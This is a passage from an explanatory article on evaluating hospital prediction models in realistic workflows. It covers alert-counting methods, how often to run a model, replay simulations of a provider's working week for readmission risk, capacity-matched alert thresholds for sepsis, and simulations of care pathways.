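They tested this on simulated patients, each represented by a point moving along a line. Crossing a boundary on the right counted as a bad outcome. Each alert triggered a push to the left, which could come too late if the point was already moving fast. They compared the results from untreated data with those from a simulated randomized trial.

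| Threshold | True positives, continuous | True positives, first alert | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 289 | 702 | 606 |
| 0.4 | 324 | 348 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 98 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 13 | 27 |

Someone who chose the threshold with the most true positives in continuous evaluation would pick 0.4 and prevent 74 outcomes instead of 606. The first-alert method gives 0.2. At 0.8 the trial exceeded the supposed upper limit, which can happen by chance because the limit is an estimate.

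The methods also give different results on real patients. Schuler and colleagues applied them to hourly scores from the Advanced Alert Monitor, a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. At a threshold of 0.04, continuous evaluation counted 406,987 alerts, and deterioration followed 7% of them within 12 hours. The first-alert method counted 61,753 alerts, and the patient deteriorated at some later point in 14% of those stays.

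The first-alert method has a weakness in long stays. It counts an alert on the first day as correct if the patient deteriorates three weeks later, and it ignores every alert in between. Schuler and colleagues accept that the method's upper limit is of doubtful use for comparing models when the timing of treatment matters. How far continuous evaluation misleads also depends on how staff respond to the alerts. If they ignore them, the old records describe fairly well what will happen.

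### Hourly, once a shift or once a day

A model that runs more often can warn sooner, but it also has more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose one patient's score rises above the threshold six hours before an event and stays there, and that such rises are spread evenly over the day. Suppose another patient's score stays above the threshold for three days without an event.

| | Hourly | Every 12 hours | Daily |
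|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait from the rise to the next run | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Chance that a run comes before the event | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| False alerts in three days, no silencing | 72 | 6 | 3 |
| False alerts in three days, 12-hour silence | 6 | 6 | 3 |

For a patient whose risk stays high, running the model hourly and silencing it for 12 hours after each alert produces no more alerts than running it once a shift, and it gives earlier warning. For patients whose scores fluctuate, hourly runs produce more alerts because they catch brief peaks that less frequent runs miss. Some of those peaks are real, such as Mr. Hale's overnight rise, which runs at 07:00 and 19:00 would have missed.

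*Continual Prediction from EHR Data for Inpatient Acute Kidney Injury* (Kate, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) compared a single prediction at 24 hours with predictions updated whenever a relevant entry changed, about 21.5 times a day. The study used 44,691 hospital stays of patients over 60. The AUROC was 0.709 for the repeated predictions and 0.57 for the single prediction, which came too late for the 12.8% of kidney injuries that began on the first day. Excluding those cases narrowed the gap, with AUROCs of 0.724 for the repeated predictions and 0.653 for the single one.

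The repeated model performed better even though a stay without kidney injury counted as a false positive if a single score exceeded the threshold at any time. But Kate and colleagues also trained the two models on different moments in the stay, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference. Waiting longer before making a single prediction made little difference. Among patients still in hospital and free of kidney injury after five days, the AUROC was 0.597 for a prediction made at admission and 0.607 for one made at five days.

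*Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* compares scores from wearable sensors with scores from nurses' periodic measurements on surgical wards. At every threshold above 1, the nurses' scores had lower sensitivity and set off fewer alarms. At a threshold of 5, they detected 27% of events and set off 0.1 alarms per patient per day. There were only 15 events, and the sensors may have differed from the nurses in accuracy as well as frequency.

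Mehta and colleagues ran P-WIN on past stays every 1, 2 or 12 hours, silencing alerts for 0, 12 or 24 hours after each one. With hourly runs and a 12-hour silence, catching 80% of events took about ten alerts per 12-hour shift in a 100-bed unit. The median alert came 10.2 hours before the event. With that much warning, a model run once a shift could catch many events, though a quarter of the alerts came less than 5.2 hours ahead.

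Computing power is unlikely to determine how often a model runs. *Artificial intelligence in sepsis early prediction and diagnosis using unstructured data* proposes running its sepsis model at shift handovers or at fixed hourly intervals, and estimates that scoring 500 patients would take about 90 seconds. That estimate does not show whether anyone would be free to respond at those times.

Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, ran P-WIN every 30 minutes for 90 days without showing staff the results. With a 12-hour silence, it raised an alert 1 to 24 hours before 73% of 99 events. Staff named patients they thought were at high risk at the unit's 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. meetings, and caught 23% of events. Their warnings were right more often, with a PPV of 10% against the model's 4%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, because it compares people with a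 model and the staff were also looking for a wider range of problems.

The median P-WIN warning came 15.5 hours before the event, but the silence between alerts can by itself produce a long lead time. Tweedy and colleagues found that some patients had an alert essentially every 12 hours for the three days before their first event. Such a patient will always have an alert between 12 and 24 hours before the event, even if the model has detected nothing new.

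## Replaying a provider's working week

In the 90-day P-WIN trial, Tweedy and colleagues counted an alert as correct if an event followed within 24 hours, whether or not anyone would have been free to see the child. A replay test also accounts for staff availability. It steps through past hospital days in order, gives the model only the data on file at each point, and limits a simulated provider to the working days and capacity of a real one.

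### The steps of a replay

1. Sort the old records by availability time, and write down the provider's clinic days, the hour of each run and the capacity.
2. Move forward to the next scheduled run.
3. List the eligible patients: those who are in hospital, whom the model can score at this point, and whom the provider has not yet seen.
4. Score each of them from the entries on file at that hour.
5. Give the provider on duty the patients with the highest scores, up to capacity.
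6. Take those patients off all later lists, along with anyone who goes home.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the records run out.
8. Count the patients whom the provider saw before the event that the model was supposed to predict.

Mišić and colleagues illustrate the procedure with ten surgical patients and a provider who works on days 3, 5, 7 and 10 and can see two patients a day. On day 3 five patients are available, and the provider sees the two with the highest predicted risks, 0.80 and 0.29. Patient 4 is not chosen that day but is still in hospital on day 5, when the provider sees them. Patient 3 goes home before day 5, so the provider never sees that patient. On day 10 only one unseen patient remains, so the second slot stays empty. The provider sees seven patients in all, four of whom later return to hospital.

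The provider works down a ranked list, so the test needs no threshold, though a hospital that prefers alerts can set one to match its capacity. The provider sees some patients at modest risk on quiet days and misses some at high risk on busy days. Patients come off the list after one visit, so the test also excludes later scores that the visit might have changed. Schuler and colleagues found that such scores are a problem in continuous evaluation.

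### Eight patients every Monday

For the full test, Mišić and colleagues used 19,331 surgical admissions to the Ronald Reagan Medical Center at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 2017 and 2018. After 969 of these admissions (5.0%), the patient came back through the emergency department within 30 days and went on to another hospital unit. The team didn't count another 779 patients who came to the emergency department but did not go on to another unit.

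The simulated provider saw up to eight patients per clinic day and chose them with one of four models. Two were logistic regressions the team trained on admissions from 2013 to 2016, one with laboratory data and one without. The other two, LACE and HOSPITAL, are widely used scoring rules for readmission. The table shows how many of the 969 patients the provider saw before they went home.

| Model | AUROC | Mondays only | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
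|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with laboratory data | 0.85 | 258 | 423 | 672 |
| Logistic regression without laboratory data | 0.73 | 155 | 263 | 502 |
| LACE | 0.74 | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.72 | 86 | 173 | 437 |

The provider saw about the same number of patients with every model, roughly 850 on the Monday timetable and 4,200 on the five-day one. The gap between the two logistic regressions therefore comes from their accuracy. On Mondays, 30% of the patients chosen by the regression that used laboratory data later returned, compared with 18% of those chosen by the one that didn't.

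Differences in accuracy don't explain the gap between the second row and the last two. LACE has a slightly higher AUROC than the logistic regression without laboratory data, but on Mondays the provider reached 91 future readmissions using LACE and 155 using the regression. The 95% confidence intervals, 67 to 101 and 133 to 176, don't overlap. Net benefit, which credits true positives and subtracts a penalty for false positives, doesn't reflect the difference either. At a threshold of 10%, it was 0.53% for the logistic regression without laboratory data, 0.50% for LACE and 0.49% for HOSPITAL.

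### Patients who go home before the next clinic day

LACE and HOSPITAL both use the patient's length of stay, so neither is available before the day of discharge. A provider who works on Mondays and uses either score can choose only among the patients going home that Monday. The logistic regressions can score a patient from the day surgery ends, so the same provider can choose among everyone still recovering in the hospital.

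If the 969 patients had gone home in equal numbers on each day of the week, about 138 would have left on a Monday. LACE ran only on the day of discharge, so even with perfect accuracy it could not have led a Monday provider to more patients than that. The logistic regression without laboratory data, with an AUROC of 0.73, led the provider to 155.

The chance that a patient is available on at least one clinic day depends on how many days the model can score them. The percentages below assume that the scoring period is equally likely to start on any day of the week.

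| Days on which the model can score the patient | Mondays only | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (day of discharge) | 14% | 29% | 71% |
| 2 | 29% | 57% | 86% |
| 4 | 57% | 86% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More clinic days therefore help the discharge-day scores most. With more days, a provider who uses the logistic regressions also goes further down the list, to patients at lower risk. With the regression that uses laboratory data, the share of visited patients who were later readmitted fell from 30% on the Monday timetable to 16% on the five-day one. With LACE it stayed at about 11%, because each clinic day brought a new group of patients being discharged. The best model found three times as many future readmissions as HOSPITAL on the Monday timetable, but only about one and a half times as many on the five-day one. *Beyond predictive metrics*, the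 team's plain-language summary, points out that the choice of model would make no difference if the provider could see every patient.

The replay works in whole days, which probably overstates how well LACE and HOSPITAL perform. The team assumed that each visit takes an hour, so eight visits fill a working day. Some patients due to go home will leave before their turn, but the replay counts all eight as seen. Patients who aren't leaving that day can wait until the afternoon. The logistic regressions also gain a little from working in whole days, because a patient whose operation ends in the evening counts as available that day.

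An early score may be less accurate than a later one. The AUROC of the model with laboratory data levels off 1.5 to 2 days after surgery, so Mišić and colleagues updated its scores over the first two days and then stopped. A hospital that waited for the better score would miss the patients who go home before it is ready. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) uses a mathematical model of how to allocate limited help to argue more generally that the usual focus on accuracy encourages organizations to wait for more information when they might do better to act early on a noisier signal. A hospital can measure the trade-off for its own patients by running the replay twice, once with scores from the day of surgery and once with scores that start two days later.

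Developers still build models that run only at discharge. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, tested one on 21,081 discharges from a Taiwanese hospital. Its inputs include length of stay and where the patient is going, and its AUROC was 0.816. Much of that performance came from one diagnosis category, planned admission or discharge, in which 74% of patients came back within 30 days, many of them perhaps by appointment. When the team removed this category and retrained the model, the AUROC fell to 0.726. The highest of the model's four risk groups had 951 discharges in the test year. A nurse who worked only on Mondays would have been on duty for roughly 136 of them. Po and colleagues have not yet used the model in care.

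A patient flagged on the first day may still leave the hospital before staff finish the work that the flag calls for. Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, simulated this for a Stanford model that estimates the risk of death within 12 months. A high score prompts doctors to offer advance care planning, a conversation in which patients say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. The team simulated 5,000 days, averaging 9.4 admissions each, by drawing repeatedly from 178 real admissions. A palliative care nurse had reviewed the charts and judged about 29% of the patients suitable for advance care planning, or nearly three a day.

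The simulation capped the doctors' daily conversations and assumed that each took an average of two days to complete, with most taking less and a few taking much longer. Under this distribution, a patient who leaves one day after being flagged has a 39% chance of having completed the conversation, and one who leaves after four days has an 86% chance. Both the cap and the delay could greatly reduce the model's benefit. Jung and colleagues concluded that offering the conversation at an outpatient clinic after discharge would probably help more than adding capacity on the ward.

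Their capacity limit is looser than the one in the UCLA replay because it applies only to patients whom the model flagged correctly, so false positives take up none of the doctors' time. Drawing patients at random also loses the real order of admissions, so the simulation would not include patterns such as a run of busy days after a holiday.

### What the visits would save

To estimate savings, Mišić and colleagues assumed that a provider's visit prevents readmission for 10% of the patients who would otherwise be readmitted. On the Monday timetable, the model with laboratory data would then prevent about 26 readmissions over the simulated period, and LACE and HOSPITAL about nine each. The team used the national average cost of a readmission for each patient's diagnosis and assumed the provider was paid $75 an hour, plus 25% for benefits on the five-day timetable. The table shows the savings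 after subtracting the provider's pay.

| Model | Mondays only | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with laboratory data | $301,990 | $469,070 | $523,850 |
| Logistic regression without laboratory data | $150,600 | $233,870 | $272,800 |
| LACE | $59,490 | $112,520 | $208,090 |
| HOSPITAL | $52,640 | $106,130 | $181,330 |

With the best model, adding Wednesdays increases the net saving by about $167,000. Adding the other three weekdays increases it by only about $55,000, because they save $363,330 but cost $308,550 in wages. Those three days would lose money if the visits prevented fewer than about 8.5% of returns. If the visits prevented 5%, the two-day timetable would save about $162,000 and the five-day one about $35,000, while LACE and HOSPITAL would lose money on all three timetables.

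The best timetable therefore depends on how much a visit reduces readmissions, which nobody has measured. Mišić and colleagues consider their assumption of 10% conservative because a meta-analysis of trials found that programmes to prevent readmission reduced it by 18% on average. But those programmes differed from one another, and nobody has tried the UCLA one on patients. The study also assumes the same 10% for a visit on the day of surgery and a visit an hour before the patient goes home. Diao, Wedlund and Kvedar (2021), in *Beyond performance metrics*, an editorial on the study, object that hospitals increasingly combine several steps before, during and after discharge. The replay understates the advantage of the early models if an early visit gives staff more time to arrange these steps, but overstates it if most of the benefit comes from teaching patients about their medicines as they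 leave.

Two accounting choices push the dollar figures in opposite directions. When a patient had several diagnosis codes, the team used the one with the most expensive readmission. The team also counted 121 weeks of provider wages, although the admissions came from only two years, because the simulation ran until the last patient had gone home. Wages are the same for all four models, so the extra weeks don't affect which model ranks first.

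### A discharge date for the daily round

Timing also matters for predictions that help a whole team plan. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* (Mahyoub, Dougherty and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts discharge dates at Virtua Health, a health system in New Jersey. A program checks every hour for patients who have been in hospital at least 18 hours and scores each patient once. The estimate appears beside the clinicians' own in the patient list for interdisciplinary rounds, where staff from several professions plan care together. The clinical team wanted one early estimate so that, for example, social workers could start asking insurers to approve rehabilitation.

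The model makes its prediction 18 hours after admission, but staff may see it much later. Suppose the round is at 10:00 every day. For a patient admitted at 15:00 on Monday, the prediction is ready by 09:00 on Tuesday, before that day's round. For a patient admitted at 17:00, it is ready at about 11:00 on Tuesday, and the team first discusses it on Wednesday, 41 hours after admission. One of the model's five possible predictions is discharge within a day, and the round will come too late for many patients with that prediction. A replay would count time from the round and exclude patients who had already gone home.

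In a test on past records, the model had an F1 score of 53%, compared with 18% for the hospital's old practice of assuming a three-day stay for everyone. In live use from January 2023 to April 2024, its F1 score fell to 44%. Mahyoub and colleagues suspect that differences between the live database and the archive used for training explain part of the drop.

Neither figure clearly shows how well the model predicts when patients leave. The model was trained to predict a national benchmark, the typical length of stay for patients in the same billing group, and the paper also lists that benchmark as an input. On average, the model's estimates were 0.12 days shorter than the benchmark, and actual stays were 0.56 days longer.

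The number of days patients stayed beyond the benchmark fell by 13,883, or 19%, between 2022 and 2023. The hospitals introduced other technology over the same period and had no comparison group, so the model's share of the improvement is unknown.

A reliable discharge date could also improve how a provider, simulated or real, chooses patients. The UCLA provider always takes the patients at highest risk, regardless of who will still be there on the next clinic day. If a patient with a risk of 0.25 is leaving on Tuesday and one with a risk of 0.30 is staying until Friday, it might be better to start on Monday with the patient who is leaving sooner, but neither team tested this.

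### How common such tests are

Dorosan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, looked for studies that tested a decision-support tool in a simulated care pathway. Of the 3,307 publications they screened, 886 proposed such a tool, but only 21 of those (2.4%) met their criteria, including the UCLA study. Seventeen of the 21 appeared between 2019 and 2023, so the method was becoming more common. They searched the database in May 2023, so we can't tell from their results how far this has continued.

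Tests that use a provider's timetable are even rarer. Of the 21 studies, which include simulations of cancer treatment and organ transplants, only five used any information about the provider, such as its capacity or how often clinicians follow an alert. None measured effects on staff, such as overtime or burnout.

The review doesn't count how many of the simulations anyone had checked against a real hospital. Dorosan and colleagues recommend such checks for future work, including comparing simulations with past records and having clinicians who know the pathway review them. Diao and colleagues argue that the workflow in the UCLA study can't be validated with data because it is speculative. Mišić and colleagues acknowledge that no provider at UCLA worked this way and that they knew of none elsewhere who did.

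A hospital can check everything in the replay except the 10% effectiveness without running a trial. It can compare the simulated list for a past Monday with the patients who were on its wards that morning. It can also ask a nurse to work from the list for a few weeks to see whether eight visits fit into a day.

### One hospital's timetable

Critics can also object that a replay of one hospital's working week may not apply elsewhere. *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?* (2026) acknowledges this problem. It simulates an emergency department that opens hallway beds and adds nurses when a model predicts crowding, and all its settings come from one institution. The simulation also leaves out communication delays and the fact that extra beds and staff arrive gradually in practice. Diao and colleagues similarly note that a single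 nurse practitioner may be an unrealistically tight limit for UCLA's 520-bed hospital.

Researchers can report results for several timetables, as Mišić and colleagues did. The model with laboratory data ranked first on all three and the HOSPITAL score ranked last, which is some reason to expect the same order at a similar hospital. The size of the advantage varied a great deal and was largest on the Monday timetable, where the provider had the least time. The five-day results are therefore more relevant to a hospital with a bigger team, though even those assume one provider and eight patients a day.

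That reply is only a partial answer, because hospitals also differ in how long patients stay, and no set of timetables from UCLA can correct for that. If most patients go home the day after surgery, a model that can score them from the day of surgery has two days in which to do so instead of one. This doubles the chance that the period includes a Monday visit, from 14% to 29%, whereas a four-day period would quadruple it.

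The objection is correct that other hospitals shouldn't use these counts and dollar figures. But AUROC doesn't reliably transfer either, as Do and colleagues found when they moved their sepsis network from Boston to Berlin, so the objection is a poor reason to go back to reporting AUROC alone. A hospital can also repeat a replay on its own patients, and needs only the dates of surgery and discharge, each day's scores, and a record of who came back.

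Some teams now plan the simulation before they have a finished model. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a 2026 protocol for a tool to find patients with a connective tissue disorder, includes such a simulation as one of its aims. The team will use APLUS, a software library for simulating how a model would work within a clinic's limits, to estimate the tool's value given the number of specialists and how many patients return for follow-up. It wants this estimate before it spends much on introducing the tool.

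## How many patients one clinician can check

The simulated provider at UCLA worked down a ranked list, so the patients at highest risk always came first. Many hospitals send alerts instead, and the clinician who answers them also gets calls about patients the model hasn't flagged. When there are more requests than the clinician can handle, some go unanswered, possibly including the most urgent. Lowering the alert threshold to catch more cases adds to these requests, so the clinician can end up reaching fewer of those cases.

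Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, describe this situation with four numbers:

- N is the number of patients the clinician covers.
- M is the clinician's capacity per shift.
- p0 is the chance that someone asks for a check on a patient the model has not flagged, for example because a nurse is worried.
- ΔP is the amount a flag adds to that chance.

If p0 is 0.1 and ΔP is 0.5, 60% of flags lead to a request and staff ignore the other 40%.

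### Filling the slots

Chan and colleagues express the threshold, τ, as a position in the ranking, so τ = 0.8 flags the top 20% of patients. The expected number of requests is then:

N × [p0 + ΔP × (1 − τ)]

Setting this equal to M and solving for τ gives the capacity-matching threshold, at which the requests just fill the slots:

τ = 1 − (M/N − p0) / ΔP

If the result is 1 or more, unprompted requests alone fill the slots, so the rule flags nobody. If it is 0 or less, the rule flags everybody.

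In the paper's example, a clinician covers 100 patients, p0 is 0.1 and ΔP is 0.5. The patients' risks of needing care are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model ranks them perfectly. The last three columns show how many of the patients who need care the clinician can expect to check.

| Share flagged | Requests | Average risk of these patients | 10 slots | 20 slots | 40 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
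| Nobody | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| Everybody | 60 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

With 40 slots, flagging the top 40% of patients leaves ten slots empty, and the clinician reaches 21 patients who need care. The threshold that matches capacity is 0.4. It flags the top 60% and fills the slots, so the clinician reaches 26 patients who need care. In practice the number would be closer to 25, because the number of requests varies from day to day and about two slots would stay empty on average.

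The result also depends on how staff respond to flags. If a flag raised the chance of a request by only 0.2, flagging everyone would produce 30 requests for the 40 slots.

### Flagging more patients than the clinician can see

With ten slots, the capacity-matching rule flags nobody because the ten unprompted requests fill the shift. The clinician checks patients of average risk and reaches five who need care. Flagging the top 30% produces 25 requests and leaves 15 unanswered, but the clinician reaches 7.1 patients who need care because the patients in the 25 requests are sicker on average.

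Flagging one more patient helps as long as that patient's risk is above the average risk of everyone with a request. Below that average, the extra request tends to take a slot from someone sicker. Chan and colleagues call the point where the two risks are equal the score-optimal threshold. In the example, this means flagging the top 29%, where the last patient's risk and the average are both 0.71.

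The best threshold is the smaller of the capacity-matching value and the score-optimal value. While slots are empty, another flag doesn't displace anyone, so the hospital should lower the threshold at least to the capacity-matching value. Once the slots are full, only the average risk of the requests matters, so the hospital should go lower only if that raises the average. With 40 slots, the capacity-matching value is 0.4 and the score-optimal value is 0.71, so the hospital should flag the top 60%. With ten slots, the values are 1 and 0.71, so it should flag the top 29%. If nobody asks for a check without a flag, flagged patients don't compete with unprompted requests, and the hospital can fill its slots from the top of the ranking.

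In this example, flagging too few patients does much more harm than flagging too many. With 40 slots, flagging 40% instead of 60% lowers the result by five patients. With ten slots, flagging 40% instead of 30% lowers it only from 7.1 to 7.0.

The calculation assumes the clinician answers requests in random order. A clinician who could sort every request by score would ignore the low-risk ones, so the hospital could safely flag everybody. Chan and colleagues also simulated clinicians who gave some slots to the highest-scoring requests and filled the rest at random. For most such mixtures, the smaller-of-two rule gave a threshold close to the best one.

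### One physician assistant and 200 patients

The same paper applies the method to sepsis alerts at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, using records from 85,160 patient encounters. A physician assistant there typically covers 200 patients per shift and can check only some of them. The team drew 200 patients at random from its test data, simulated a shift, and repeated this 8,000 times at each capacity from 10 to 100 checks. A check counted as a success if the patient developed sepsis within the next eight hours.

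The team compared its rule with two fixed thresholds, which flag the top 20% and the top 40% of patients. The sensitivities below come from the paper, and the remaining rows follow from the formula for requests, with p0 = 0.1 and ΔP = 0.5.

| | Nobody flagged | Top 20% | Top 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0% | 66% | 78% |
| Requests per shift | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Sepsis patients reached with 20 slots | 10% | 22% | 16% |
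| Sepsis patients reached with 40 slots | 10% | 43% | 33% |
| Sepsis patients reached with 60 slots | 10% | 43% | 49% |

With 20 slots, the assistant reaches fewer patients with sepsis when the model flags 40% of patients than when it flags 20%. Flagging 40% would still score better on an ordinary test, because it catches more of the cases.

In the simulation, clinicians reached up to 40% fewer cases with the fixed thresholds than with the best threshold. A hospital that reached 40% fewer cases would need 67% more slots to make up the difference. The loss is much larger than in the 100-patient example because sepsis is rare and concentrated among the highest scores. For the Epic model, the score-optimal threshold flags only the top 8%, or 16 patients.

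The paper's main text reports that the capacity-matching rule does poorly when capacity is low, but the appendix reports almost no loss at any capacity. The main text must be right, because with 20 slots or fewer the rule flags nobody and the assistant finds sepsis only by chance.

The formula's recommendations are questionable at high capacity. With 100 slots it flags 160 of the 200 patients, which assumes that staff respond to the 160th flag as readily as to the first. It also treats an unnecessary check as harmless unless that check takes a slot from another patient. Staff who received so many flags would probably start ignoring them, which would lower ΔP and make the calculation wrong. Chan and colleagues allow for a limit on the number of flags, but not for staff responding less as the number grows.

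The paper also considers two strengths of alert, a passive mark on a dashboard and a direct page. If staff can answer only a few pages, the hospital should page about the highest-risk patients and mark the next group on the dashboard. Marking everybody on the dashboard reached up to about 60% fewer cases at low capacity, because even a weak prompt leads to requests about low-risk patients.

### Comparing models at the thresholds a ward would use

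AUROC covers the whole ranking, so it can rise when a model sorts the bottom half of the ward more accurately, even though a hospital with 20 slots would never send alerts about those patients.

The operational AUC (OpAUC) that Chan and colleagues propose counts only thresholds the hospital would use. For each capacity the hospital expects to have, the developer finds the model's best threshold and calculates the share of true cases the clinician would reach:

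(M/N) × (p0 + ΔP × sensitivity) / (p0 + ΔP × share flagged)

The OpAUC is the average of these shares. The formula applies when the requests fill the slots. Dividing by requests penalizes a threshold that gains sensitivity by flagging many more people.

The team compared the Epic model (AUROC 0.826) with an XGBoost model it had trained on the hospitals' own data (AUROC 0.806). With 10 to 30 slots, the XGBoost model caught 13.1% more sepsis cases than the Epic model on average, and up to 22.8% more, because it ranked patients better near the top of the list. Its OpAUC over this range was 0.39, compared with 0.34 for Epic. Another XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.854 but did no better than the first at any capacity. Above about 40 slots, all three models performed almost equally.

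The ratio of the OpAUCs fits the simulated gain, but the values themselves look too high. If the table's 66% sensitivity is for Epic, then Epic's OpAUC can be at most about 0.31.

The gain is also small in absolute terms. In the data, sepsis followed within eight hours of 0.7% of observations. At that rate, 200 patients would include about 1.4 cases per shift, and the assistant would reach roughly one case every two shifts. With a 13% improvement, the assistant would reach about one more patient with sepsis every 16 shifts. That may be worthwhile because changing the threshold is easy, but a hospital would need a long trial to detect the improvement.

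### Estimated inputs and late predictions

A clinician working with the team estimated the figures of 200 patients, 0.1 and 0.5 from experience. The team tried a range of values for the assistant's capacity instead of estimating it. A hospital could measure p0 and ΔP by recording how often staff request checks on unflagged and flagged patients. In a simulation of this approach, 100 past records were enough to set a threshold that came within about 1% of the best result, though the simulated staff followed the model's assumptions exactly.

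The main simulation gives every unflagged patient the same chance of a request, so nurses are no better than chance at picking out the sick ones. Real nurses do better, which makes unprompted requests more valuable and flags less valuable. Chan and colleagues account for this in an extension and find that the hospital should then flag fewer patients, but they don't apply the extension to the sepsis data.

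The test also includes predictions made after staff had begun to suspect sepsis. It counts sepsis from when a patient has both organ failure and an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, so a high score after the order but before the organ failure counts as an early detection. Kamran and colleagues found with the original Epic model that removing such predictions can eliminate a model's apparent accuracy.

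This could also affect the comparison between models. The XGBoost model's inputs include antibiotics, and patients already receiving them probably have some of the highest scores. The model's advantage came from the top of its ranking, so part of that advantage may come from patients whom the assistant had little reason to visit. Rerunning the simulation using only scores from before the first order would test this.

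### Counting help the patient would have had anyway

Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, show how to account for usual care patient by patient. In a study from two hospitals in Sherbrooke, Quebec, they tested alerts that would prompt doctors to discuss treatment goals with patients likely to die within a year. The system would run after midnight and flag patients admitted the previous day. Because doctors' time was the main limit, Taseen and Ethier set each model's threshold to flag the 10% of admissions with the highest scores, about six a day.

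In 3,773 hospital stays, the patient died within a year of admission. Staff had already recorded the patient's wishes about resuscitation in 2,599 of these stays (69%), so an alert would be correct but would add nothing by this measure. Taseen and Ethier therefore counted only alerts for the other 1,174 stays. If each model gave the same number of alerts and doctors acted on all of them, the best of four models would reach about 400 of the 1,174 stays and the weakest about 200. The best model would help one additional patient for every 5.4 alerts, compared with every 10.9 for the weakest. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.86.

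The study also estimated the burden of the extra discussions on doctors' time. It inferred how doctors value that time from how often they already recorded the wishes of patients who survived the year. By this standard, only two of the four models were better than usual care.

The main weakness is assuming that doctors act on every alert. If they acted on half of them at random, each model would help half as many patients. The ranking of the models would stay the same, but there would be less reason to install any of them.

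### When one slot is not enough time

In the Stanford simulation of advance care planning, the daily cap and early discharges both reduced the benefit. Jung and colleagues reported the remaining benefit as a percentage of the benefit expected if staff completed every conversation the model correctly prompted.

| Limits in the simulation | Benefit remaining |
|---|---|
| One conversation a day | Just under 50% |
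| Conversations take two days on average | About 75% |
| Conversations take four days on average | 62.5% |
| Three a day, two days on average, 10% of patients decline | About 65% |
| The same, with half of the missed patients seen after discharge | 76% |
| The same, with all of the missed patients seen after discharge | 90.5% |

Each extra daily slot helped less than the one before, and a limit of five was almost as good as no limit. Extra slots don't help patients who leave after one day. An outpatient clinic can help those patients and the ones the ward had no time for. At every starting capacity, adding a clinic that reached half of the missed patients helped more than adding another daily slot on the ward. Even a perfect clinic stops near 90% because it can't help patients who decline the conversation.

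Jung and colleagues measured benefit as money saved on later care, using trial data collected in 2002 and 2003. After adjusting for inflation, a conversation with a suitable patient saved $8,472, and one with an unsuitable patient cost $3,324. The percentages would change at a hospital with different costs. Savings are also a poor measure of whether patients get the care they want.

### Simulating the whole route to treatment

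Some predictions lead to a chain of steps, each with its own limits. APLUS, the software library in the Ehlers-Danlos protocol, simulates such chains. The user writes a text file that lists the stages a patient can reach, the rules or probabilities for moving between them, and any limited resources, such as appointments. The program then sends patients through the stages one day at a time and adds up the value of their outcomes.

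APLUS's *Tutorial (PAD)* uses the example of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs that causes no symptoms in about half of patients. Three models for finding undiagnosed cases have AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.81. The simulation covers 500 days, with an average of 35 clinic visits a day. A specialist sees two patients a day on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Patients who need the specialist but aren't seen within 30 days go untreated.

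The tutorial compares two ways of using the predictions:

- A central team of nurses reviews the day's predictions together. It follows up either the patients with the highest scores or a random selection of those above a threshold.
- Each doctor sees an alert during the patient's visit and decides alone whether to act on it.

Doctors who refer patients separately can't compare their patients with everyone else's, so low-risk referrals can take the specialist's few appointments. Chan and colleagues describe this crowding-out problem. The nurses can avoid much of it by ranking patients before they refer anyone.

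In the example settings, a doctor has an 80% chance of reading the alert and then a 95% chance of ordering a test, and a referred patient has an 80% chance of following through. About 61% of flagged patients who need the specialist therefore join the queue. The tutorial cites studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts. If doctors read only 4%, the share joining the queue falls to 3%, and even a model with an AUROC of 0.96 could do little for patients who need the specialist.

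APLUS reports the benefit as a percentage of what the same model would achieve without limits on staff or appointments. It assigns each outcome a value between 0 and 1. Medication raises the value for a patient with moderate disease from 0.85 to 0.90 and lowers it for a healthy person from 1.00 to 0.95. One unnecessary prescription therefore cancels out the benefit of one useful prescription, so a low threshold can do harm even when the clinic has time for everybody. The sepsis simulation has no penalty for unnecessary treatment.

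The results depend on probabilities that someone has to supply. The tutorial uses the same probabilities for every doctor and patient, and treats the specialist's decision as always correct. A hospital can at least vary these settings and see whether it would still prefer the same model and workflow.

*Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* plans to report accuracy at the threshold that best balances PPV and sensitivity, and to use a stricter threshold to estimate how early the tool could identify patients. APLUS will then find the threshold that produces the most benefit with the number of monthly appointments available at the specialist clinic. A correct referral will count for more the more years of diagnostic delay it avoids, and each unnecessary referral will subtract a fixed amount.

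### Setting the number of staff from the predictions

A hospital can also choose the threshold on medical grounds and then work out how many staff it needs. With Chan's figures, flagging the top 20% of 200 patients produces 40 requests a shift. If one assistant can make 20 checks, the hospital needs two assistants.

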